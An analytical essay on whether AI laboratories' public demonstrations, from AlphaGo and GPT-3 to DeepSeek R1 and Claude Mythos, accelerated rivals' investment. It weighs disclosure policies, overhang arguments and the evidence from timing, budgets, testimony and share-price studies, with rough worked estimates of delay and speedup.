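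The two replies seem to disagree about how far behind the next laboratory is. If it is three months behind, holding back gives the world at most three more months and may cost the careful laboratory a fortune. With a two-year lead, holding back could give the world much more time, and the laboratory would probably stay ahead. But laboratories hide their progress from each other, so a company rarely knows how large its lead is. Keeping capabilities quiet to avoid alarming rivals also makes it harder for those rivals to tell when they could safely wait.

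Amodei's own answer is to change what companies compete over. Anthropic voluntarily promised not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar voluntary policies. Amodei hopes this will become a "race to the top" in which companies copy each other's precautions. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, welcomed the policies but told Perrigo that such a process "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive", and that governments should set the thresholds.

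### Disclosure in 2025 and 2026

Secrecy about methods had become normal by then, mostly for commercial reasons. In December 2022, Cottier had predicted with 70% confidence that the three leading developers of language models would publish less each year. He expected their main motive to be protecting their lead and intellectual property. When OpenAI described GPT-4 three months later, it disclosed that it had filtered some erotic text out of the training data but gave few other details of how it had built the dataset. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, part of an index of how much AI companies disclose, quotes the company's explanation, which cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models.

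What a company hides can show whether it is protecting trade secrets or trying to avoid speeding up rivals. A company protecting trade secrets will hide its methods but advertise its results, because results bring in customers. A company worried about racing has a reason to hide its results too, as Anthropic did with Claude in 2022. OpenAI published GPT-4's test scores but withheld how it built the model, which looks much more like protecting trade secrets.

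Anthropic stopped waiting for others to go first with Claude 3 at the latest, and its current rules for holding a model back concern what people could do with it. At CFR in 2025, Amodei said the company's next safety level would apply to models that could help an unskilled person make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Such a model would need protection against theft and would have to refuse that kind of help. Amodei's description of the levels included no requirement to withhold a model because it might speed up competitors.

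Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent example of a company holding back a model. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, reports that Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Mythos on 7 April 2026 but declined to release the model to the public. Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that Anthropic at first gave it only to selected companies, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had a similar model. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes a media frenzy over the dangers Anthropic had cited, which the Trump administration's response made worse. Competitors therefore learned what such a model could do, although very few people could use it. When Anthropic held back the first Claude, it also kept the news of the model to itself.

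## Why labs publicised capabilities despite the worry

Anthropic kept the first Claude quiet partly to avoid starting a race, but few other laboratories held back in this way. Between 2016 and 2022, most announced their systems within months of building them. Even OpenAI did so, although its staff had talked about "accelerating racing" before they published work on scaling. Laboratories mainly wanted to attract researchers, money and customers. Some of their staff also believed that publicity made AI safer, because it warned the public or because small steps would be easier to cope with than one large one.

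### Researchers, money and customers

AI researchers build careers on results that other people can see, so a lab that hides its work has less to offer them. In 2016, Sutskever privately defended openness "for recruitment purposes". In 2022, Cottier found that developers of models like GPT-3 almost always published their designs and training settings, even when they withheld the code and weights. Cottier suspected they did this partly because the best researchers like to work where outsiders can check and admire the results. Cottier estimated that knowing GPT-3's settings would save a team copying the model only about 8% of its computing costs (1% to 20%), or roughly $440,000.

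The main finding of a paper on a new capability can help a rival far more than the settings used to achieve it. Labs also compete largely for people who already work in the field. If OpenAI and DeepMind both publicise their work to attract the same few dozen researchers, neither gains much advantage over the other, and everyone else learns what both can do.

Laboratories needed publicity more to win customers than to raise money from investors. They could show investors their work in private, as DeepMind probably did with its Atari program before Google bought it, but customers can't buy a product they have never heard of. When OpenAI opened GPT-3's API in June 2020, it wrote that products were one way to make sure it had enough funding to succeed, and that the income would help pay for research, safety and policy work. By September 2020, it had received tens of thousands of applications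 to use the API, according to its announcement of a licensing deal with Microsoft.

Competitors can also learn from figures like that how large the market is. *How should OpenAI communicate about the commercial performances of the GPT-3 API?*, a question on an online forum, raised the possibility that a display of success would lead competitors to invest more in large models. It is unclear whether OpenAI's number influenced any of them, though AI21 was offering a similar model within a year. OpenAI could have advertised to customers without publishing the size of the queue.

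### Warnings and influence

OpenAI presented its GPT-2 announcement as a warning. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, agreed that people needed to debate machine-written text, but it objected to hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them. OpenAI's nine months of follow-up research partly answered this objection.

Warnings about AI can also encourage people to build it. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made this argument in *What AI companies can do today to help* (2023), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He thought some of the main risks of AI were hard to understand and take seriously, whereas people easily grasp that AI is "powerful and scary" and that they had better make sure people like themselves build it. Altman's 2015 proposal to Musk followed similar reasoning, although no particular demonstration seems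 to have prompted it.

Publicity can also let a lab influence how others behave. Solaiman and colleagues drew on OpenAI's experience with GPT-2 to recommend better coordination and more responsible publication. Hugging Face and AI21 followed OpenAI's example for a while, which they probably would not have done if GPT-2 had been obscure.

But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI later described withholding GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and blamed it on having expected AGI to arrive in one sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed this account and argued that the staged release had already been gradual. Shevlane, whose thesis drew on 42 interviews with AI researchers, found that new rules on sharing research have an insecure footing in the existing scientific field.

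After joining Anthropic, Karnofsky said in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025) that a leading company can develop cheap safety measures that others might adopt, try out policies that regulators could later require, and gather data on what advanced AI can do. A company needs a strong model to have influence in these ways, but most of them don't require a spectacular announcement.

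In the 2023 essay, he also suggested testing any decision that a company presents as good for humanity by asking whether a desire for commercial success alone would explain it just as well.

| Demonstration | Likeliest reasons for publicity | Evidence | Would commercial success explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Scientific credit | Inferred from the paper in *Nature* | Partly, as prestige for Google |
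| Dota 2 bot, 2017 | Attracting researchers and proving OpenAI was "for real" | The founders' emails from the year before | Largely, since OpenAI needed staff and funds |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Warning people and setting an example | The announcement and later interviews | Partly, since OpenAI was hiring and seeking investors |
| GPT-3 paper, 2020 | Researchers' credit | Interviews with staff | Poorly, since OpenAI tried to make the paper dull |
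| GPT-3 API, 2020 | Income, and learning from real use | The launch announcement | Yes |
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Users and investors for a new company | Inferred from its paid website and quick fundraising | Yes |

The same motives are easy to find in 2026. On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They objected to AI companies using mathematical problems as benchmarks, and to announcements so rushed that they left no time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, described the companies as racing to solve the best-known problems to demonstrate what their models can do. The haste is easiest to explain if each company expects a rival to announce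 first. The Leiden Declaration, another mathematicians' statement, had already warned of a commercial incentive to overstate capabilities, as The Next Web reported in June. That charge fits mathematics less well than most fields, because other people can check a proof. Publicity is also not the only motive. The industry sees theorem proving as a route to more general reasoning, according to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the medallists' objections "will not age well", because what counts as mathematical understanding has always changed.

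### The argument that somebody else will publish

The expectation that others will soon reach the same result is also an argument against keeping quiet. A laboratory that says nothing loses the credit, the recruits and the customers to whoever announces the result first, and its silence delays the news by only a few weeks.

The argument is strongest for small ideas that many people can try. Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until early 2021, gave the example of having a language model write out its reasoning step by step. Several people outside OpenAI discovered this independently within two months of GPT-3's release, so keeping it secret would have achieved almost nothing.

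The case for publicising a result is weaker when rivals could reproduce it but don't believe in the approach. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued that OpenAI's competitors had the money to copy GPT-3 but lacked "the courage of their convictions". He was commenting on *Are we in an AI overhang?* (Jones, 2020), a forum post written two months after the GPT-3 paper. Rethink Priorities later reached a similar view of Google and DeepMind. If that is right, keeping quiet about GPT-3 could have delayed rivals by months. But Branwen was judging DeepMind from outside and underrated it, since the work that led to Gopher had already begun.

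Scott Alexander wrote in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that rivals had matched OpenAI's language and image models within a few months, so its research had "moved everyone forward together" without giving it a lead. That estimate is too short for language models, since Meta took two years to match GPT-3. Fast imitation also doesn't clearly show that OpenAI's research moved rivals forward, because they may have been about to publish anyway.

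Even with a rival close behind, the argument takes it for granted that the rival will publish. Suppose, purely for illustration, that laboratory A has a result now, B will have it in three months, C in nine and D in eighteen. If only A stays silent, the world waits three months. If B and C stay silent too, it waits eighteen. Let *p* be the chance that B stays silent if A did, and also the chance that C stays silent if A and B did, and assume that D always publishes. The expected delay from A's silence is then

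3 + 6*p* + 9*p*² months,

which comes to 3 months if *p* is 0 and 8.25 months if *p* is one half.

A's silence can raise *p* by reducing the pressure on B. While nobody has announced anything, B's investors aren't asking why it has fallen behind and its customers aren't leaving. Once A has published, B protects very little by staying quiet. So each laboratory can truthfully say that its own silence would change little if the others publish, although they could change a good deal by all staying silent.

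A laboratory can't imitate a competitor's restraint if it doesn't know about it. OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 influenced other companies because OpenAI announced it, but the announcement also told them what GPT-2 could do. Anthropic told the public nothing about Claude in 2022, and OpenAI went ahead with ChatGPT. A laboratory can partly avoid this problem by announcing a general policy without naming any result, as Anthropic did in 2023, though competitors then have to trust that it is following the policy.

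Laboratories also may not want to wait. Amodei has compared their situation to a prisoner's dilemma, but in the 2025 interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky strongly rejected the idea that everyone wants to slow down and feels forced to race. If Karnofsky is right, *p* is low, because a company that wants to race won't hold back just because a rival stays silent.

### Gradual exposure and the overhang

A more ambitious defence of publicity holds that early demonstrations can make AI safer even if they bring it sooner. OpenAI made a modest version of this claim in 2020, writing that safe deployment would be hard to get right and that it would learn from watching customers use the API. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), published three months after ChatGPT, went much further, arguing that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and introduce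 regulation while the stakes are relatively low. In a passage reproduced in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, an online discussion of the statement, OpenAI added that "many of us" thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, partly because an early arrival would leave "less of a compute overhang".

An overhang is a supply of unused resources, such as hardware, money or ideas, that could already produce much more capable AI if somebody thought of using them. In a July 2020 post, Jones argued that GPT-3 had exposed a large one. Jones estimated that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together were spending very roughly $100 billion a year on research and equipment, so one of them could plausibly spend $1 billion on a model a hundred times larger. Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger such projects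 within months.

None had appeared nine months later, when Jones called the post "pretty 'shrill'" and conceded that convincing the people with the budgets was much harder than expected. The post's figures also suggest a physical limit. Jones estimated that training GPT-3 in a year would have taken about 1% of the chips NVIDIA sold to data centres in a quarter, so a model a hundred times larger would have needed a whole quarter's sales.

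The case for using up an overhang early is that if companies already train the largest models they can, the next jump has to wait for new chips and eventually new factories, which take a long time to build and are hard to hide. If companies hold back, chips and ideas pile up, and whoever finally uses them may go from a weak system to a dangerous one before anybody can study the systems in between. As an extreme example, Christiano thought the world would be safer if people had somehow trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more and worse computers, because further progress would have been harder to pay for and easier to regulate.

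He also put rough numbers on the exchange for one kind of progress, the software that lets language models carry out tasks as agents. He guessed that speeding up AI by a day through such work would give back half a day later, because somebody would already have made the easy improvements. He also guessed that a day with very powerful systems to study is worth about two days now. The trade pays off if

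(days returned per day lost) × (value of a later day ÷ value of a day now) > 1.

Christiano's figures give a product of 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is break-even. He was open to estimates of the days returned from 0 to 0.9, which would put the product between 0 and 1.8, and he thought a later day might be worth much more than two.

The answer therefore depends on what a demonstration leads people to buy. Christiano expected that speeding up advances in the quality and quantity of chips now would lose further time later instead of giving any back. A demonstration that persuades Google to train a bigger model on chips it already owns uses up an overhang, but one that persuades investors to pay for new chip factories helps create the next overhang. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum post setting out the premises of OpenAI's argument, lists a sudden increase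 in the capital available for computing among the things that could undermine that argument. Publicity is a likely cause of such an increase. The post also warns that a ban on large training runs would create an overhang, so restraint has a drawback on this account too.

Commenters on OpenAI's statement noted that Altman was raising money to manufacture AI chips, which is hard to reconcile with worrying about an overhang. One concluded that the argument was probably a rationalisation of what Altman wanted to do anyway. Another pointed out that OpenAI had delayed GPT-4 partly to reduce acceleration, so "many of us" may mean that its staff disagreed.

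Alexander objected that OpenAI wasn't being gradual. He argued that a company that wanted society to adapt would release one model, then wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could from it before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 soon afterwards. Safety researchers told Alexander that they already had enough work with existing models. But one said the case for going faster had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. That was about a year before GPT-2, so the argument may justify OpenAI's early language models better than the releases it was written to defend.

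OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the drawbacks of deployment, such as "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits, but it didn't say how it would tell when that had happened.

### Karnofsky and Christiano on how much acceleration matters

In December 2022 Karnofsky described AI development as a race between cautious developers, who want time to make their systems safe, and incautious ones. In an essay two months later, he concluded that a lab should by default put out fewer "flashy demos and breakthrough papers". He expected many incautious companies to join the race if too much money arrived too fast. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world within ten years, and safety research, common standards and protection against theft were at a very early stage.

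Some people told Karnofsky that after ChatGPT it was too late to avoid hype. He answered that the public quickly forgets a story when nothing new happens, and that investment still had plenty of room to grow. He also suspected that hype from demonstrations could be more dangerous than the direct harm from misuse. If so, a company that filters a model's output but advertises its abilities is guarding against the smaller danger. He called this his best guess and accepted that companies need to recruit and raise money. His wife worked at Anthropic and held equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so his advice ran against his household's financial interest, at least in the short run.

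Christiano took nearly the opposite view. Writing in 2023 about tests of language models, he made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were five to ten times as large as the harm from any acceleration. He argued that developers who underestimate their own systems take too few precautions, and that governments respond to clear evidence of what AI can do. He also argued that the people pushing hardest for progress learn the least from such information, because they work with the models every day.

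Christiano was defending test results, which are very different from a public match, but his disagreement with Karnofsky is partly about who learns what. GPT-3 counts against Christiano's position, because Google and DeepMind were among the best-informed laboratories and still seem to have learned from it that scaling was worth paying for. Every leading laboratory already believed that by 2023, so his claim was much more plausible when he made it than it would have been in 2020.

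Christiano also thought people exaggerate how much any one contribution speeds up AI progress. Between 2017 and 2020 he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they rate highly. OpenAI later used the method for ChatGPT. Christiano guessed that this and his other work on language models had put him among the hundred people who accelerated AI most, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent, which at 0.3% is about four days over four years.

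Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought this far too low. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and attributed most of that effect to human feedback. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had closed a gap between what people believed about language models and what the models could do, and that GPT-4 would probably have closed it soon afterwards. He added that the claimed effects of all the events blamed for speeding up AI would add up to far more than the total investment to be explained. That is a good reason to distrust such claims taken together, but ChatGPT could still account for a large share of that investment.

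## How much rival investment would have come anyway

Christiano's objection to adding up such claims also applies to the earlier demonstrations. Companies and governments spent far more on AI in 2022 than in 2016 for many reasons, but most accounts of a famous demonstration mention only one.

### Why it is hard to name a cause

All the laboratories were responding to the same conditions. Computing was getting cheaper, researchers were publishing their methods, and neural networks had been winning contests since 2012. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) cites an estimate that the computing power used in AI research had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than elevenfold a year. With growth that fast, a large rise in spending will follow almost any demonstration, whether or not the demonstration caused it.

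The record is also biased toward successes. Cottier could trace companies that finished a large language model after GPT-3, but companies that failed to get a project funded or ruined a training run usually tell nobody. Leaving them out makes rivals look quicker than they were and understates their spending. Some teams may have seen GPT-3, decided they couldn't keep up and worked on something else, in which case the demonstration reduced competition. The famous demonstrations are themselves a biased sample, because people don't call a demonstration a "shock" if it had no effect.

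Officials who want money also gain from a story about a crisis, investors from one about a boom, and writers from one about a turning point. The phrase "AlphaGo shock" became so common in South Korea that Maeng (2018), in *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society*, studied it as a buzzword, along with the rhetoric of the people who used it.

Sometimes the claim that a demonstration increased investment appears only in a caption. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019), a paper about copying one of AlphaGo's successors, reprints a chart of investment in Chinese AI start-ups in 2017. The caption says "China drastically increases AI spending" following AlphaGo's victory, but the chart's heading is about investors splurging on a handful of companies. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* places the 2019 renewal of a state fund for the chip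 industry "after China's AlphaGo moment" and the 2024 renewal after ChatGPT's launch. Those dates are right, but the government created the fund in 2014 and has added money every five years, which looks more like a schedule than a series of reactions.

### Ways to test a claim

Knowing how long such projects take helps show which ones began before the GPT-3 paper and so couldn't have been responses to it. Cottier estimated that Meta needed 78 days to get from the start of the OPT-175B project to a trained model, and Meta published about four months later. A company that announced a model of this size within six months of the GPT-3 paper would therefore probably have started before it. A later announcement is much weaker evidence of when a project began. DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after the paper, so at Meta's speed it could have started after the paper came out, and only Irving's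 recollection rules that out.

Plans and budgets that predate a demonstration are good evidence of what would have happened without it, because the people who wrote them didn't know it was coming. Budgets are better evidence than plans, since governments often announce programmes they never pay for. It also matters whether spending was already rising for an unrelated reason. According to *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, venture investment by Chinese governments surged after 2014 and then grew faster than private venture capital, so state money would probably have reached more AI start-ups after 2016 even if AlphaGo had lost.

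Insiders' testimony can reveal motives that the timing of events can't. It deserves more weight when the speaker has little to gain from it. For example, LAION's founders got no credit for originality by admitting that DALL-E gave them the idea.

An increase in spending may be new money, money already planned for later, or existing spending under a new label. Spending sooner can speed up a rival even if total spending stays the same, but relabelling can't. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) shows how to look for relabelling by examining Chinese companies that, before 2022, had talked about AI much more than others in their industry while investing little in it. After ChatGPT's release, their score for AI talk rose by 0.385 relative to other companies and their score for real investment fell by 0.215. Companies picked for an unusually large gap between words and spending would normally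 move back towards the average, so the widening gap is fairly convincing evidence that they were exploiting the fashion for AI.

If competition drives the response, the rivals with the most to lose should respond most. South Korea's government was not a rival of DeepMind, so publicity explains its plan better. If publicity was the cause, reactions should have been strongest in countries where Go is popular. South Korea and China fit that pattern, but the United States also published a national AI research plan in 2016, and Ding found evidence that China used American strategy as a reference point for its own.

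### The cases compared

The table shows the results of the tests of timing, earlier plans and testimony for each case. The last column gives the confidence in the verdict, which can be high even if the effect was small.

| Demonstration and response | Time to start from nothing? | Earlier work or plans? | Testimony that it mattered? | Would the response have come anyway? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
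| AlphaGo: South Korea's 2016 plan | No | Yes | Yes, from the president | About three-quarters of the money, perhaps announced later | Medium |
| AlphaGo: China's 2017 plan | Yes | Yes | Two unnamed advisers | A similar plan within a year or two | Medium |
| AlphaGo: Tencent's Go program | Yes | Unknown | None | Not as soon | Medium |
| Dota 2 bot: DeepMind's work on StarCraft | No | Yes | None | Yes, as far as anyone can tell | Low |
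| Dota 2 bot: talks on a for-profit OpenAI | No | Yes | Musk's email | Yes, within weeks or months | Medium |
| GPT-2: Grover and the students' copies | Yes | None known | Yes | No, or not in that form | High |
| GPT-2: Megatron and CTRL | Yes | Unknown | Little | Probably, within months | Low |
| GPT-3: DeepMind and Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, some months later | Medium |
| GPT-3: Naver, AI21 and Chinese companies | Yes | Unknown | Only indirect | Probably, but later or smaller | Low |
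| GPT-3: EleutherAI, OPT-175B and BLOOM | Yes | None known | Yes | Only if another closed model had provoked it | Medium |
| DALL-E: LAION, DALL-E mini and ruDALL-E | Yes | None known | Yes | Not as soon | High |
| DALL-E: CogView | Barely | Probably | The makers deny it | Yes, at nearly the same time | Medium |
| DALL-E 2: Google's Imagen | No | Yes | None | The model would, but perhaps not the announcement | High |
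| DALL-E 2: Stable Diffusion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but later or with less money | Medium |
| Stable Diffusion: end of the DALL-E 2 waiting list | Yes | Yes | None | Yes, within weeks | Medium |
| Make-A-Video: Imagen Video | No | Yes | None | Yes | High |

The effects are clearest for students, volunteers and small teams, who had no earlier work and later explained why they had started. These groups also had the least money. Large companies and governments nearly always had some earlier work, so a demonstration could change when they acted or how much they did, but seldom whether they acted at all. Naver, AI21 and the Chinese companies spent far more than the volunteers, but there is hardly any public evidence of their motives.

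### Two quiet advances in early 2020

If publicity matters, advances that attracted little of it should have drawn less response from rivals. On 28 January 2020, Google described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Microsoft followed in February with Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters and was then the largest published language model of its kind. Researchers noticed both, but no government responded to either with a funding plan, and the volunteers who gathered on Discord that July wanted to copy GPT-3 instead.

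This is weaker evidence for the effect of publicity than it seems, because the two little-publicized models also demonstrated less capability. Neither was known for few-shot learning, as GPT-3 was. A fair comparison would need two systems that differed only in how much attention they got.

The quiet models are more useful as evidence of what companies were already spending. Four months before the GPT-3 paper, Google had already trained Meena using about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, according to the figures Cottier used. That is more than a third of GPT-3's total and about ten times the trend for language models at the time. Google used this computing to train a fairly small model for a long time, so GPT-3 may have changed how Google used its computing more than how much it was willing to spend.

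Turing-NLG also makes possible a rough check on how early GPT-3 came. From GPT-2 in February 2019 to Turing-NLG a year later, the largest published model grew from 1.5 billion parameters to 17 billion. At that pace, a model with *N* billion parameters would have appeared

12 × ln(*N*/17) / ln(17/1.5) months after February 2020.

The trend reaches GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in late January 2021, eight months after the GPT-3 paper, and Gopher's 280 billion in April 2021, about four months after DeepMind finished that model. Both results are compatible with Cottier's estimates. But the calculation is based on two models and on parameter counts, which are a poor measure of ability. GPT-2's fame may also have steepened the trend.

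### What researchers have measured

Nobody appears to have published a quantitative study that isolates the effect of AlphaGo, GPT-3 or the image generators on rivals' investment. The closest is Ahmed and Wahed's study of an earlier demonstration, a neural network called AlexNet. In 2012 AlexNet, which had been trained on graphics chips, won ImageNet, an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs, by a margin that surprised even the organisers. Within weeks, companies began offering to buy out its makers.

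Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019 and counted those with at least one author from any of 46 large technology companies. Ten of the conferences were about AI. For each of these, they estimated how many company papers it would have had if deep learning had not taken off, using a combination of trends from the 47 non-AI conferences that closely matched the AI conference before 2012. The estimated effect is the difference after 2012, about 44 extra company papers per conference each year. Large companies outside technology showed no increase.

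Two checks support the method. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect when they treated software engineering conferences as if the contest had affected them, or when they pretended that the contest had taken place in 2009.

It is less clear what caused the 44 papers. AlexNet showed everyone that deep learning worked and how to do it on cheap hardware, so the study can't separate the effect of the publicity from the effect of the method. The increase was small until 2014 and much larger from 2016, reaching about 180 papers per conference in 2019, roughly half of the eight-year total. By then Google had built its own AI chips and AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, and either could have contributed to the increase. The study also took its companies from a 2018 list of the world's largest, which favours firms that had benefited from the boom.

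A more basic problem is that the estimate compares the real world with one in which deep learning never took off. To measure how much AlexNet sped companies up, the comparison would have to be with a world in which another team won with a similar network a year or two later. None of the 47 other conferences can provide that comparison. A study of GPT-3 that used, say, robotics laboratories as the comparison group would have the same problem.

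At least one careful study looks at AlphaGo's effect on Go players. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) compares professionals who could study with AI programs to others who couldn't because they were doing military service. The players with access improved relative to the others only after open-source programs arrived, around the end of 2017. When they could only watch AlphaGo's moves, there was no significant difference between the groups. Investment is very different from skill at Go, but access to CLIP's weights likewise helped small teams more than seeing DALL-E's samples did.

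Most other studies use share prices and begin with ChatGPT's release or later. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, ranked companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could affect. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, buying shares in the most exposed companies and betting against the least exposed earned 5%. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 65 model releases. Over the three trading days around the 29 by leading developers, shares in exposed companies beat those in less exposed ones by about 1.1%, compared with 0.3% around the 36 by others. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) extends the approach to government bonds, starting with GPT-3.5 in November 2022.

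Camacho's (2024) master's thesis, *The Effect of Technological Advancements in Artificial Intelligence and Automation*, goes back to the first GPT in 2018 and DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold in 2020. Camacho found that energy companies' shares reacted more often than software companies'. Few investors had heard of GPT in 2018, so other news most likely moved energy shares in those weeks.

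Even a sound study of share prices measures what investors expect companies to earn, not what rivals spend. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) comes closer by examining actual spending after Anthropic released a new version of its coding agent in September 2025. Over the next three quarters, capital spending grew about 9.6 percentage points faster for each standard deviation increase in a company's exposure to AI. Research spending showed no significant difference after controlling for other company characteristics. However, the exposure measure comes from share prices before the release, and investors may already have known which companies were planning to build data centres.

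A similar study of AlphaGo may still be possible. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) divides Chinese cities into areas about two kilometres across and compares the creation of new firms after ChatGPT in areas with and without earlier AI patents. Researchers could repeat this with patents from before 2016 and firms founded after AlphaGo's match in Seoul. This would show whether firm creation rose more in areas with earlier AI patents, but not whether AlphaGo or cheaper chips caused the difference.

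### DeepSeek and South Korea's "fresh shock"

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that nearly matched OpenAI's best and cost far less to use. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that NVIDIA's shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January because investors thought cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. The most quoted figure, a training cost of about $5.6 million, was for R1's base model, which DeepSeek had released on 26 December 2024. Markets moved a month later, after people had tried R1 and analysts had written about it. This delay resembles the one between the GPT-3 paper and the tweets about it.

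Share prices turned out to be a bad guide to investment. NVIDIA's shares fell after R1, which suggested that rivals would spend less, but Taboga found that demand for AI chips did not decline in the following eighteen months.

Taboga also compares R1 with Kimi K3, which another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released in July 2026. The main American share index fell by 1.5% both times. But Kimi K3 was priced much like the leading models, and its closest Chinese competitors, Zhipu AI (35%) and MiniMax (17%), lost the most, as one would expect if the most exposed rivals react most. Alibaba and Tencent, which have many other businesses, lost about 1%. Taboga doesn't treat either pattern as proof that the releases caused the losses, since companies were reporting earnings in both periods and the war between the United States and Iran escalated during the second.

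South Korea's response to R1 is unusually well documented and makes a good comparison with 2016. On 5 February 2025 the acting president, Choi Sang-mok, called DeepSeek a "fresh shock" when he announced a technology fund of at least 34 trillion won ($23 billion). Kim (2025) explains in *Korea to launch $23 bn high tech fund, bracing for Trump 2.0* that the fund was also a response to American trade policy and would support battery and biotech companies, so the full amount should not be counted as a reaction to DeepSeek.

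The government's national AI committee almost certainly existed before R1, since Asia Business Daily's *Choi Acting President* describes its third meeting, on 20 February. Yet within days of the R1 shock, an English-language summary by TechNode reported that the government would soon set up the committee, and presented it as a consequence of the shock.

The government's purchases of AI chips are easier to interpret. It had already planned to acquire 30,000 by 2030. In early February the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, moved the target to the end of 2026 or early 2027 and said the money had been planned anyway, "so this is just bringing it forward", according to Asia Business Daily. Such a statement is rare and useful because it shows when the spending would otherwise have happened. Parliament approved an extra 1.9 trillion won for AI on 1 May, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Supplementary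 Budget of 1.9 Trillion Won Finalized*. By July the ministry was spending about 1.46 trillion won on 13,000 chips, according to the OECD. If it would otherwise have bought the same number every year from 2025 to 2030, it would have had 13,000 in about August 2027, roughly two years later.

DeepSeek did not cause all of that. *South Korea wants to stockpile 10,000 GPUs* (Lim, 2025) also cites Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project announced in late January, and a plan for a huge data centre in France. At the committee's February meeting, Choi mentioned American and European investment before he mentioned DeepSeek. Politicians were also competing with each other. An industry official quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Ruling and Opposition United by DeepSeek Shock* complained that parliament, ministries and local governments were "competitively rushing to create AI agendas".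 Researchers with access to the ministry's budget drafts from before 27 January could see how much it had planned to request before the markets panicked. Drafts from before March 2016 would show what it had planned before AlphaGo.

### From a rival's earlier start to faster progress

Some assumed numbers show how much can be lost between a rival's reaction and the progress of the field. Suppose a demonstration leads a rival to start a project 12 months sooner than it would have if nothing else had happened. But suppose there was also a 50% chance that something else, such as another laboratory's paper, would have prompted the rival within six months. If that could have happened at any time in the six months with equal probability, it would have come after three months on average. The expected acceleration is then

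(0.5 × 12) + (0.5 × 3) = 7.5 months.

A rival that starts later also benefits from cheaper chips and from useful tools that other people publish in the meantime. If each month of waiting would have saved the rival a quarter of a month's work, starting early lets it finish only about 5.6 months sooner.

The frontier moves only if the rival overtakes the leader or makes it hurry. Suppose that the earlier start gives the rival a 10% chance of overtaking, which would bring the next major advance forward by four months, and a separate 30% chance of making the leader hurry, which would bring it forward by two. In the remaining 60% of cases nothing changes at the front. The expected effect is

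(0.1 × 4) + (0.3 × 2) = 1 month.

So in this example, a rival that starts a year sooner speeds up the frontier by a month. The result depends mostly on how the leader reacts. If the rival had an 80% chance of making the leader hurry, and the leader then finished six months sooner, the total speedup would be 5.2 months. With five such rivals acting independently, the chance that at least one affects the frontier rises from 40% for a single rival to 92%, so responses that look harmless one at a time may be important together.

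Cottier already tried to allow for what would have happened without GPT-3 when estimating six months for DeepMind and Google, so an estimate like this shouldn't go through the first step again. The example also leaves out what the demonstrator gains. A laboratory that uses the fame from a demonstration to raise money for a much larger model can speed up frontier progress even if no rival reacts.
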